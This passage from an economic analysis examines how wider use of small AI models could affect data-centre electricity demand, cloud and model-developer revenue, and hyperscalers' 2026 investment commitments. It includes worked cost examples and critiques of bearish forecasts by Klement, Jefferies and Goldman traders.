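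Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, 12 per cent more than in the quarter to October, but the next quarter is a week longer, so growth per week is only about 4 per cent. Nvidia's forecasts tend to be cautious, and its revenue in the quarter to October was 7 per cent above the middle of its forecast range. Kress also raised the growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70 to 75 per cent (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). To meet the demand it expects, Nvidia has committed $390 billion to suppliers, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, so it would lose heavily if demand fell short.

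### How much electricity small models could save

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, just over 1.5 per cent of the world's total. In November 2026 the IEA projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. Spencer and Singh's central projection in April had been 950 terawatt-hours.

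The IEA also uses three alternative cases, which it introduced in its 2025 report *Energy and AI*. The last column gives that report's figures for 2035, in terawatt-hours.

| Case | Main assumptions | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and suppliers and grids overcome their shortages | 1,700 |
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply | 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI services as Base, but with models of the right size for each task, more efficient models and more work on devices | 970 |
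| Headwinds | Slower adoption, weak returns on investment and local obstacles to building | 700 |

The High Efficiency case is the closest of these to a large shift towards small models. It saves 230 terawatt-hours compared with the Base case, or 19 per cent. But it assumes that people use AI as much as in the Base case, so it leaves out rebound, the extra use that greater efficiency can cause. If extra use offset half of the saving, the reduction would be 115 terawatt-hours. Some of the saving also comes from moving work to devices such as laptops. The data-centre total excludes the electricity these devices use, and they use more energy per answer than data centres do for the same model.

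The Headwinds case saves more than twice as much as High Efficiency, so the cases depend more on how much people use AI and how much companies build than on how efficient models are. Spencer and Singh now expect Lift-Off to be closer to the Base case in 2030 than they did a year earlier, because suppliers cannot build fast enough. They expect High Efficiency to diverge from the Base case later, because heavy investment is under way and agents are spreading.

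Spencer and Singh project that AI-focused data centres will use 465 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. Moving 40 per cent of inference to small models would cut computing by 11 to 24 per cent, according to the earlier estimate, which assumed a tenfold saving per task. If electricity use fell in proportion, small models alone would save roughly 50 to 110 terawatt-hours, or 5 to 12 per cent of the total for all data centres, though a rebound in use would reduce this saving.

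Moving simple questions to small models would barely reduce data centres' electricity use. Spencer and Singh calculate that 10 billion AI queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 terawatt-hours a year at 1 watt-hour each, which is a high estimate. That is less than 1 per cent of the electricity data centres currently use. Large savings would require small models to take over agents' steps, long reasoning or other work that uses much more energy per request.

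### How shortages hide a fall in demand

Even a large drop in demand might not show up in chip sales or electricity use at first. Suppose customers want 30 gigawatts of new AI servers in a year, but manufacturers can deliver only 20. If small models reduce what customers want by a quarter, to 22.5 gigawatts, manufacturers still sell 20 and only the waiting list shrinks. Sales fall only when demand has dropped by more than a third. The supply limit in this example is realistic. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year until 2027.

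Similarly, electricity use may not fall when demand for computing does. If a data centre has a 100-megawatt grid connection and more customers than it can serve, a more efficient model lets it serve more of them with the same power. The site keeps drawing close to 100 megawatts until no customers are waiting.

Chips and memory could become plentiful while power is still scarce. Spencer and Singh report waits of two to three years for transformers, around five years for gas turbines, and five to ten years for grid connections in many places. If demand weakened while only power was scarce, chip prices would probably fall first, and operators would still compete for the few sites with a grid connection.

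The queue for grid connections is an unreliable sign of demand. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts, and some of the proposed projects are speculative. Cancelled projects are also weak evidence of falling demand, because local opposition can stop a data centre that has plenty of customers. In the second quarter of 2025, US communities blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion.

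The IEA's projections would also be slow to reflect a shift to small models, because the IEA calculates electricity use from the number of servers that manufacturers are expected to ship. The shift would affect the projections only after it had changed the industry's shipment forecasts, or if the IEA adjusted its assumptions directly.

### Which data centres would lose work first

Small models replace inference but not training. That doesn't necessarily make data centres near users more exposed than remote training campuses, because distance matters little for most AI requests. A signal takes less than a tenth of a second to cross the United States and back, while generating a 300-token answer at 50 tokens a second takes six seconds. Operators can therefore run inference on a distant campus, and when demand falls they can move the remaining work to whichever sites are cheapest to run. Sites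 with expensive electricity or inefficient cooling would probably fall idle first, wherever they are.

The largest AI sites in the United States also tend to be near cities. Spencer and Singh examined 21 of them, with planned capacities of 600 megawatts to 5 gigawatts, and found that 19 were within 65 kilometres of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people.

Developers can cancel a project they have not started much more cheaply than they can close a finished data centre. About 65 per cent of the capacity under construction worldwide is in existing clusters of data centres, compared with nearly 55 per cent of the capacity that developers have announced but not begun. Cancelling unstarted projects would therefore disproportionately affect new locations. In Virginia and Ohio almost all planned capacity is in existing clusters, while in Texas most of it is in new ones.

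A data centre in an established cluster is also easier to reuse. If an AI company leaves a site in Northern Virginia, the owner may be able to let the space to cloud or business customers who want to be near the area's dense network connections. A campus built for a single AI developer, with cooling and power equipment for extremely dense racks, has fewer possible tenants. It could still switch from training to inference, but small models would have reduced the amount of inference work to compete for.

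The effect on electricity suppliers could be greatest in places with a few very large projects. In the Middle East, the planned gigawatt-scale data centres have about ten times the capacity of all the data centres now operating there, so cancelling or delaying just one could change the host country's outlook for electricity demand.

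## What would happen to the revenue of cloud providers and AI developers?

When a customer moves work to a small model, some of the money it saves would have paid for chips and some would have gone to the large model's developer. How much revenue each company loses depends on what it sells.

Companies that sell proprietary models by the token, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, set their prices largely by what the models can do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most about 32 cents of each extra dollar of revenue on answering requests. The rest has to cover training, research, staff and any profit.

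A company that hosts open-weight models also sells tokens, but competition with other hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. The host pays nothing to train the model and makes its money mainly by keeping its chips in use.

A company that rents out chips charges by the hour or sells capacity under long contracts, whatever model the customer runs. Most of its costs stay the same when a customer leaves, because it has already bought the chips and buildings. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had revenue of $45.98 billion and operating income of $17.77 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 39 per cent, up from about 35 per cent a year earlier. If revenue had been 10 per cent lower and costs the same, operating income would have been 26 per cent lower.

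The big cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out chips, host open-weight models and resell other developers' models. Google also sells its own Gemini models.

### Following $100 through the chain

In an illustrative case, a customer spends $100 a month on a proprietary general model, then moves $60 worth of the work to a small model that costs 90 per cent less. The moved work now costs $6, so the bill falls to $46. Spending returns to $100 only if the customer does ten times as much of the moved work. After a tenfold fall in price, that requires an elasticity of 1.

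Suppose also that the developer and an independent host rent chips from the same cloud provider. For every $100 of revenue, the developer pays $30 in chip rent and the host, which has a thinner margin, pays $80.

| Where the moved work runs | Customer's total cost | Developer's revenue | Developer's revenue after rent | Cloud provider's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, before the move | $100 | $100 | $70 | $30 |
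| Small model from the same developer | $46 | $46 | $32.20 | $13.80 |
| Open-weight small model at an independent host | $46 | $40 | $28 | $16.80 |
| Open-weight small model hosted by the cloud provider | $46 | $40 | $28 | $18 |
| Open-weight small model on the customer's own machines | $46 | $40 | $28 | $12 |

In the last row, the $6 goes on hardware, electricity and upkeep instead of cloud services.

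The developer loses much more than the cloud provider. When the work moves to an independent host, the customer saves $54, of which $42 was the developer's margin on that work. The customer's price falls tenfold, but rent for the work falls a little less than fourfold, from $18 to $4.80. The fall in rent is roughly in line with the threefold reduction in computing in the main worked example for a single task.

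The cloud provider also needs less growth to recover. If it hosts the small model itself, it receives $6 for work that used to bring in $18 of rent, so its revenue returns to $30 once the customer does three times as much of that work. That requires an elasticity of only about 0.48. Estimates from OpenRouter range from about zero to just over 1, so they don't show whether a cloud provider would recover its revenue. If the work moves to the customer's own machines, the cloud provider loses that rent however much the work grows.

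The table assumes that rent adjusts to use, but many developers have promised minimum payments. If the developer in the example still owes $30, it has $10 left after rent instead of $28. The cloud provider still receives its $30. If it also hosts the small model, it receives another $6, so its revenue rises at first. It loses revenue later, when the contract ends or if the developer can't pay.

Cloud companies that design chips could also earn something by selling them for work that leaves their data centres. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that sales of systems built around Google's AI chips, called TPUs, contributed meaningfully to the cloud unit's growth. Amazon intends to sell its Trainium chips outside AWS from late 2027. But these systems are for large buyers, and a firm running one small model is more likely to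 buy a single GPU from another supplier.

### Cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026

Revenue at the three largest cloud providers has shown no sign of falling so far. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the Azure figure, which was the first that Microsoft had published in dollars.

| Cloud | Revenue in the quarter | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
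| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |

Together they added about $39 billion to their quarterly revenue in a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by 40 per cent in each of the next two years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), which would nearly double its revenue.

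Neither these figures nor Nvidia's sales can show how fast cloud providers would have grown without small models. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply, so any chips that small models free up can go to other waiting customers.

Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from many developers, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while spending on it by Fortune 500 companies rose nearly sevenfold, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If those companies are typical of Bedrock's customers, its revenue grew strongly even though the average price per token fell by about 60 per cent. Customers may have moved to cheaper models, reused more stored input or paid lower prices for the same model. Amazon's figures don't separate these causes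 or show how much of the growth came from lower prices.

### How much of the backlog comes from a few developers

Contracted backlog is the value of services that customers have agreed to buy but the provider has not yet delivered. Scott (2026), in *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog*, reports that Microsoft's backlog rose 73 per cent in a year to $677 billion. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion. 王 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜*, puts Google Cloud's orders at 3.7 trillion yuan, or more than $500 billion.

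Much of the cloud providers' backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed AI computing contracts it identified, of which OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. About $300 billion of the total is owed to Microsoft, mostly by OpenAI, and the two developers owe Amazon $248 billion. If all of that were still in the backlog, it would make up about 44 per cent of Microsoft's and 43 per cent of Amazon's. The true shares are probably lower, because the total counts contracts at their full original value and includes some that set only a maximum spend.

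AI developers also provide a good deal of cloud providers' current revenue. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. The average for the previous four quarters was $6 billion, based on the annual total in dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). The $10 billion was equivalent to 30 per cent of Azure's revenue, but some of it was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's own sales, not payment for Azure. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes about 70 per cent of its AI revenue to OpenAI.

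Smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips can depend even more on one buyer. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that the largest customer provided 30 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in one quarter and 33 per cent of Nebius's.

Small models threaten cloud providers' revenue mainly by reducing the computing capacity that AI developers need to rent. If thousands of firms move routine work from Claude to a small model hosted on AWS, Amazon gains hosting revenue straight away but loses much more if Anthropic then renews less capacity. Existing contracts delay that loss to different degrees. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Anthropic can still leave its minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't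 fix the breach. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how firm those commitments are.

### Revenue, commitments and customers' cost control

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier, mostly because investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upwards to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which, unlike OpenAI's, includes sales made through cloud partners. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualised.

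By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI's computing commitments equal nearly 15 years of revenue at the $50 billion rate, or about ten years at $70 billion. Anthropic's equal about ten years of its revenue. Both companies need to grow a great deal to afford what they have ordered, but the contracts run for many years, so these ratios don't mean that either is about to run out of money.

Investors in AI developers' suppliers are sensitive to doubts about the developers' revenue growth. On 8 October, the day of the report on OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell by 8 per cent and Oracle's by 6 per cent. Other news may have contributed, and the report described a difference in accounting, not a loss of customers.

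In June the Financial Times reported a more direct threat to both developers, whose growth could slow as customers try to control costs. PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) summarises the report. Customers' bills had risen because agents use more computing than chatbots and developers had moved from flat subscriptions to charging by the token. Executives said they had capped use, told staff to choose the right tool for each task, switched to older and cheaper models, or adopted open ones. Surveys of customers also show pressure to control costs.

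Results since June only partly fit that warning. Figures from Anthropic's prospectus imply that its quarterly revenue rose by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter, which is less than the $6.8 billion rise in the second but still growth of nearly half in three months. Customers' cost control may have slowed growth, but so may OpenAI's price cuts in July or a shortage of computing, since Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity. Of the measures that executives described, a cap on use reduces the developer's revenue and demand for the cloud provider's computing by similar proportions, whereas a switch to a cheap open model takes more from the developer.

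### How developers are responding

Developers can offer a cheaper tier to keep customers who want to save money. After its July price cuts, OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6.1 Terra to $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to dasTECHNO. In the $100 example, a developer that keeps the moved work on its own small model has revenue of $46 instead of $40.

A cheap tier may also attract work that would have stayed at the full price. Each further dollar of work that moves reduces the developer's revenue by 90 cents. If more than $6.67 of the remaining $40 moves, the developer earns less than if it had offered no small model and lost the original $60 of work to a rival. A cheap tier is safest when customers can easily see that it isn't good enough for their harder tasks.

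Some companies publish small models that anyone can run, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi. This makes more commercial sense for Google and Microsoft than for OpenAI, because they have cloud businesses that can charge for the chips that run a free model. OpenAI earns nothing when another company hosts gpt-oss, but it may still gain if developers who start with gpt-oss later pay to use its larger models.

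Another response is to route requests inside the product, so that customers don't choose a model. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that 90 per cent of queries to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, used an automatic mode that picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost. Microsoft hasn't said how many of those queries went to small models. When the customer pays a fixed subscription, the seller keeps whatever routing saves, which would be $54 in the $100 example. The developer of the large model would lose the work whether the customer or the seller kept the saving, unless it also owned the product.

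Microsoft is also adding usage charges on top of its subscriptions. The number of Copilot customers paying them grew by more than 75 per cent over the quarter. Revenue from these charges can grow as agents do more work, but customers can also limit their spending. On licences for small and medium-sized businesses, the default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the reseller can set it to zero. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts that customers now ask, "Can I own the weights? Can I manage my costs?"

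When a company charges for results, its revenue doesn't depend on how many tokens it uses. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved. Suppose a conversation takes five exchanges like the parcel question, at 1.35 cents each on a large model. The model costs 6.75 cents, and a small model that costs two-thirds less saves 4.5 cents. The shop still pays 99 cents, the software company keeps the saving, and the model developer loses most of its revenue from the conversation. Developers can keep the saving by selling finished work directly, but then they have to pay for every failed attempt.

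### How long a model can earn

A developer has little time to earn back the cost of training a model, even without competition from small models. Zhang and colleagues tracked 62 versions of frontier models on OpenRouter, starting four weeks after each version's first traffic. The typical version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks, three-quarters within 20 weeks and 96 per cent within a year. Developers announced a version's retirement after a median of 11 months, when it had about a fortieth of its peak share.

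Better models caused most of this loss. Newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. Price cuts on existing models had almost no effect. But new versions also offered more ability per dollar, so a customer could switch from an old model to one that was better, cheaper or both. The study doesn't show how much share small models took, because it groups versions by developer and ability, not by size.

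A model version can lose market share without losing revenue if total spending grows fast enough. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, and among versions still on sale after a year, the median one earned only 8 per cent less than at the start. Total revenue at the largest developers grew more slowly than spending on OpenRouter. If the market had grown at their pace and the version had lost the same share, its revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent.

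Slower market growth would therefore make it much harder to recover the cost of training. Suppose a version of a model starts out earning $1 billion a month. If the market grows fast enough to keep the version's revenue level, it earns $12 billion in its first year. If the market doesn't grow and the version's share falls at a constant percentage rate, by 96 per cent over the year, it earns about $3.6 billion. Small models could slow growth by lowering customers' total spending, even if no customer who wanted the best model switched to them.

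Zhang and colleagues expect large companies that have built and tested a system around one version of a model to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, which gives the developer more time to earn revenue from them. Developers also carry much of what they learn into the next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this knowledge loses 40 to 50 per cent of its value a year, far less than a single version does. A developer that could no longer afford to train a successor would keep that knowledge, but its existing models would lose most of their customers within months.

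## Which investment plans would be exposed?

The companies that build and rent AI data centres have signed for much of the capacity they expect to need in 2028. If small models keep demand below those expectations, each company's loss depends on how much it can still cancel and what the finished capacity earns.

### What the companies have promised to spend

The four largest hyperscalers spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald puts at 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Three of the four have raised their 2026 spending plans since January, and Microsoft's plan is well above Fitzgerald's January estimate.

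| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | about 45 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | over 210 |

Microsoft's third-quarter figure is the total minus the others. The company cut its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so the cut is not a sign of weak demand.

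For 2027, Google expects capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will spend about $1 trillion in total. In September the market expected $990 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Bank analysts have since cut their forecasts of AI capex by about 10 per cent for 2027 and by 30 to 40 per cent for later years, according to 新浪财经's *Token支出增速出现停滞高盛警示AI投资逻辑生变用量持续增长但企业支出放缓 AI资本开支预期遭下调* (2026). Cutting $990 billion by 10 per cent would still leave spending more than a fifth above its 2026 level.

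This spending now takes almost all the cash that the four companies generate. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) was $62.4 billion in the year to September, 70 per cent less than in the year before, and Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

Google's parent Alphabet generated $42.3 billion in cash from its operations in the quarter and spent $51.4 billion on capex, leaving a gap of $9.1 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares and bought back no stock. Part of the gap came from two unusual items, a $5.2 billion European fine and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory, some of it for sales of Alphabet's own AI chips. Without them, operating cash would have roughly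 covered capex.

The long-term commitments are larger than a year's spending. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) summarises Alphabet's quarterly filing, which lists $924.4 billion of commitments to buy chips, servers, electricity and other things, including video rights. Alphabet has another $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not started. Microsoft had $329 billion of such leases in August, according to *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler*, a newsletter article. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, gives a total of more than $3 trillion for the four companies and Oracle. These sums overlap with the capex plans, because a chip that Alphabet has promised to buy becomes capex when it arrives.

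### What they can still change

A company that wants to cut back can most easily drop projects it has not started. The periods below are typical, but individual contracts vary.

| Commitment | Time from order to use | Accounting life or term | What the buyer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Several months to more than a year | Five to six years | Delay or cancel later deliveries, sometimes for a fee |
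| Company's own building | Two to three years for a large campus | Seven to 40 years | Stop before construction, or fill a finished building more slowly |
| Leased building | Two to three years | Often 10 to 20 years | Little after signing, unless the landlord is late |
| Power supply | Up to ten years for a new grid connection | Often ten years or more | Use less, but still pay a minimum |
| Debt | Weeks | Five to 40 years | Refinance, at the market's interest rate |

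Some contracts reduce the buyer's risk. Meta will own 20 per cent of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion. It will lease the Louisiana site from 2029 and the Texas site from 2028. Meta can leave the Louisiana site after the first four-year lease term, but it has guaranteed part of the site's value to its partners for 16 years.

Utilities have made power contracts stricter to avoid building lines for data centres that never open. Since 2025 the Ohio utility AEP has required large new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. An operator that switches off half its servers there would cut its power bill by much less than half.

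Accounting delays the effect of overspending on profit. When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost as depreciation over the server's expected life. Alphabet recorded capex of $51.4 billion and depreciation of $8.4 billion in the same quarter. If 65 per cent of that capex went on servers and networking equipment with six-year lives, the quarter's purchases will add about $5.6 billion to annual costs until 2032. If the equipment proved useful for only four years, the annual cost would be $8.4 billion.

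Companies disagree about how long servers will last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. These changes don't affect cash, but they affect how soon investors see lower profits.

### Why chips could stay busy but earn less

A shift to small models is unlikely to leave working chips without a use. GPUs are general-purpose chips, so an operator that loses customers for a large model can load a small one onto the same hardware within minutes, or use the chips for training. Google's and Amazon's own AI chips can also run many kinds of model.

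A shift to small models could still make chips less valuable. If a small model needs a third of the computing that a large one does, each chip can do three times as many tasks, and chip owners have to find that extra work or compete for the work that exists. An owner will accept any rent above the cost of running the chip.

For an H100, that minimum is low. Including its share of the server and cooling, the chip draws about 1.6 kilowatts, which costs around 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose the owner paid $30,000 for the chip and its share of the server. At a rent of 50 cents an hour, it makes sense to keep the chip running, but the owner would need nine years to recover the money, even with no idle time and no other costs. That is longer than the chip's accounting life, so a chip can be fully used and still be a poor investment.

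### Klement's case against data centres

The investment strategist Joachim Klement makes the boldest case that the plans are too large. In *If this is true, the hyperscalers are toast* (Klement, August 2026), he argues that small models on desktop computers can already replace large ones in four out of five uses. He infers that the world needs "many fewer data centres" and that they may be the worst investment in AI. Klement sells investment research, so he benefits when a striking forecast attracts attention, though he discloses no bet on the outcome.

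Klement's evidence is the million-question study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. He reports that small models matched or beat large ones on 98.6 per cent of chat tasks and 62.5 per cent of reasoning tasks, or 81.2 per cent when he weights the two by how often each kind of task occurs. His figures are close to the study's results, but they depend on choosing the best small model for each question and cover only single requests, not the many steps of an agent's task. He concedes that small models succeed at less than half of agent tasks.

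Even if the 81.2 per cent figure is correct, it is a share of questions, not of computing, so it would not support Klement's conclusion about data centres. Suppose that those questions, being short, account for 40 per cent of the computing used for inference. If training and research take between a third and 70 per cent of all computing, moving the questions to desktops would remove 12 to 27 per cent of all computing from data centres. If the questions accounted for 80 per cent of inference computing, data centres would still keep 47 to 76 per cent of all computing. Klement's conclusion also requires developers to lose so much revenue that they stop training large models.

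Klement makes a more basic mistake about energy. He writes that small models on local devices do about seven times as much inference per watt as large models in the cloud. The study compares the same small model on local and cloud hardware, and finds that the cloud chips are 1.4 to 7.4 times more efficient per query. The blog post *Small Is Beautiful* (2026), which largely agrees with Klement, quotes the relevant passage. A small model on a laptop can use less energy than a large model in a data centre, but running the small model in the data centre can save even more.

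Klement also overstates progress on difficult questions. He gives success rates of 85 to 92 per cent on the third and fourth of five difficulty levels, and 51.5 per cent on the fifth. The passage that *Small Is Beautiful* quotes from the study gives about 32 per cent on the fourth level and 5 per cent on the fifth, up only 1.5 percentage points since 2023.

His estimate of a $10 trillion American market for small models, which he attributes to the study, is not a guide to lost sales either, because the value of work that a model could help with is different from what customers pay for the model. The estimate is about a third of US GDP, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of well under $200 billion in the autumn of 2026.

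Klement's argument about prices is stronger. If many small models are good enough, their developers will have thinner margins, and buyers will have less reason to pay for the most advanced chips. Local hardware has also improved since the study collected its data in October 2025. *Small Is Beautiful* cites Nvidia's RTX Spark laptop chip, which has 128 gigabytes of memory and can run a model with 120 billion parameters.

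The same blog post quotes Toby Nangle of the Financial Times, who objects that large open-weight models threaten the income of OpenAI and Anthropic but use data-centre capacity just as closed models do. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it far too large for an ordinary PC.

### Shorter queues and cheaper tokens

The investment bank Jefferies reached a similar conclusion in September, partly from different evidence. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of its report, Jefferies argues that companies will run more small models locally and that some data centres could become stranded assets that never earn back their cost. Banks with strong privacy requirements already have reason to keep AI on their own machines. Jefferies sells research and trading services to investors, so it earns money when they act on its ideas.

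Part of its case is based on an index from Swerve Research Technologies, which tracks how long requests wait in Anthropic's server queues. Judging by the index, the servers' utilisation had fallen by September to 26 per cent below its peak in January and February. But waiting times measure utilisation only indirectly. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait at 95 per cent utilisation is about twice the wait at 90 per cent, so a small change in load can look like a large one unless the index corrects for this effect.

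New capacity could also explain lower utilisation. According to Parekh, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and planned to reach 5 in 2026 and more than 15 by 2028. If its capacity doubled between the winter peak and September while utilisation fell by 26 per cent, the computing in use rose by 48 per cent. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about three and a half times that of the first quarter, which doesn't suggest that customers were leaving.

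Other news from the same month points to a shortage. ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were looking at sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because capacity was scarce. Earlier deals had been for hundreds of megawatts or more. Jefferies takes Meta's talks about renting up to $10 billion of computing to Anthropic as a sign that Meta needs outside customers. The talks also show that Anthropic wanted more computing than it had.

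Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs's trading desk made a stronger argument in September, based on prices. An index of the average price customers pay per million tokens fell 29 per cent in August to 97 cents, having peaked at $2.05 in May. 赵 explains in *每百万Token跌破1美元* that the index weights prices by use, so it falls both when sellers cut prices and when customers move to cheaper models. Privorotsky argued that data centres have to earn money, so selling more tokens doesn't help if prices fall faster than use grows.

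He gave the example of a 30 per cent price fall and a 20 per cent rise in use, which would cut revenue by 16 per cent. On OpenRouter in August, however, tokens rose by 47 per cent and spending by 7 per cent. At that monthly rate, spending would more than double in a year. According to 金融界's *Token跌穿一美元”的图表刷屏全网* (2026), the note came from a trading desk and was not an official Goldman forecast. The article calculates that use must rise by 40.8 per cent to offset a 29 per cent price fall, and predicts that any surplus will appear first in old chips, indebted cloud companies and data centres without long-term customers.

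Privorotsky also expects companies to pay by the token less as they turn to local hardware. He argues that a company will buy a $5,000 to $15,000 machine once its monthly bill exceeds the machine's monthly cost over its life. A $10,000 machine that lasts three years costs about $280 a month before electricity, and many companies' bills would exceed that. They would still need a model that is good enough and someone to look after it. Thomson Reuters, which adapted an Alibaba model for its own products, spent about $40 million over two years on staff and computing, although the final training run cost only about $450,000.

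The newest data are worse for sellers of tokens. By early December, Goldman's Anshul Sehgal was telling clients that spending on tokens had stalled for six weeks, after growing by about 10 per cent a month. 新浪财经 reports that token spending through Ramp, a company that manages business spending, rose 42 per cent in July but only 1.5 per cent in August and September combined. On OpenRouter, token use rose 39 per cent over four weeks while spending stayed flat.

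This is a serious warning about revenue, but it doesn't show that computing has stopped growing. With 39 per cent more tokens, total computing would fall only if the average token needed at least 28 per cent less computing. Switching to small models or reusing stored input could achieve that reduction, but a price cut alone would not change the computing needed per token. The figures also cover only six weeks and come from companies that can switch suppliers easily.

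Chip rents have risen, whereas they should have fallen if small models had already freed large numbers of chips. 董, in *72%的Token消耗却仅占27%的支出*, reports figures that another Goldman employee, Bobby Molavi, gave in October. Since January, rents had risen by 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 35 per cent for the older H100. Even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent than in January. Privorotsky had pointed to falling H100 rents in August, but rents can fall briefly and still rise over the year. The increases also support six-year accounting lives for now, though a shortage can keep old chips profitable only while it lasts.

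### The companies' replies

The hyperscalers answer that customers want more capacity than the companies can supply. Their executives have an interest in telling investors this, but rising rents and developers' search for small sites support the claim. 李 reports in *AI Token支出指数跌近20%,用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象* that advanced GPUs and high-bandwidth memory could stay scarce until 2028. The same article cites a warning from the research arm of the insurer Allianz that the gap between growth in AI investment and growth in sales is 46 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the telecoms boom that ended in 2001. A shortage in 2026 is good evidence of demand for servers bought that year, but much weaker evidence of demand for a campus that opens in 2029.

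Jassy defends Amazon's spending with a forecast that AWS will grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in annual revenue in five to ten years. At its third-quarter rate, AWS's annual revenue is about $184 billion, so reaching $1 trillion would take growth of about 40 per cent a year over five years, or about 18 per cent a year over ten. By Fitzgerald's count, AWS's capex in the quarter was $51.1 billion, more than its revenue of $46 billion. "We can fund this plan," Jassy said, and Amazon's other businesses make that believable, but being able to pay for the capacity doesn't guarantee a return on it.

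Meta's plans are the most relevant to efficiency. It told investors that Muse, its personal AI assistant, is very expensive to run but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same results, it raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range by $5 billion (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). If Muse's efficiency rises tenfold, its use must grow more than tenfold before it needs more computing than it does today. Meta may expect that much growth, or it may want the chips for training and advertising. The plan shows that one large buyer doesn't see efficiency as a reason to spend less, but Meta would have to justify its existing orders even if that view were wrong.

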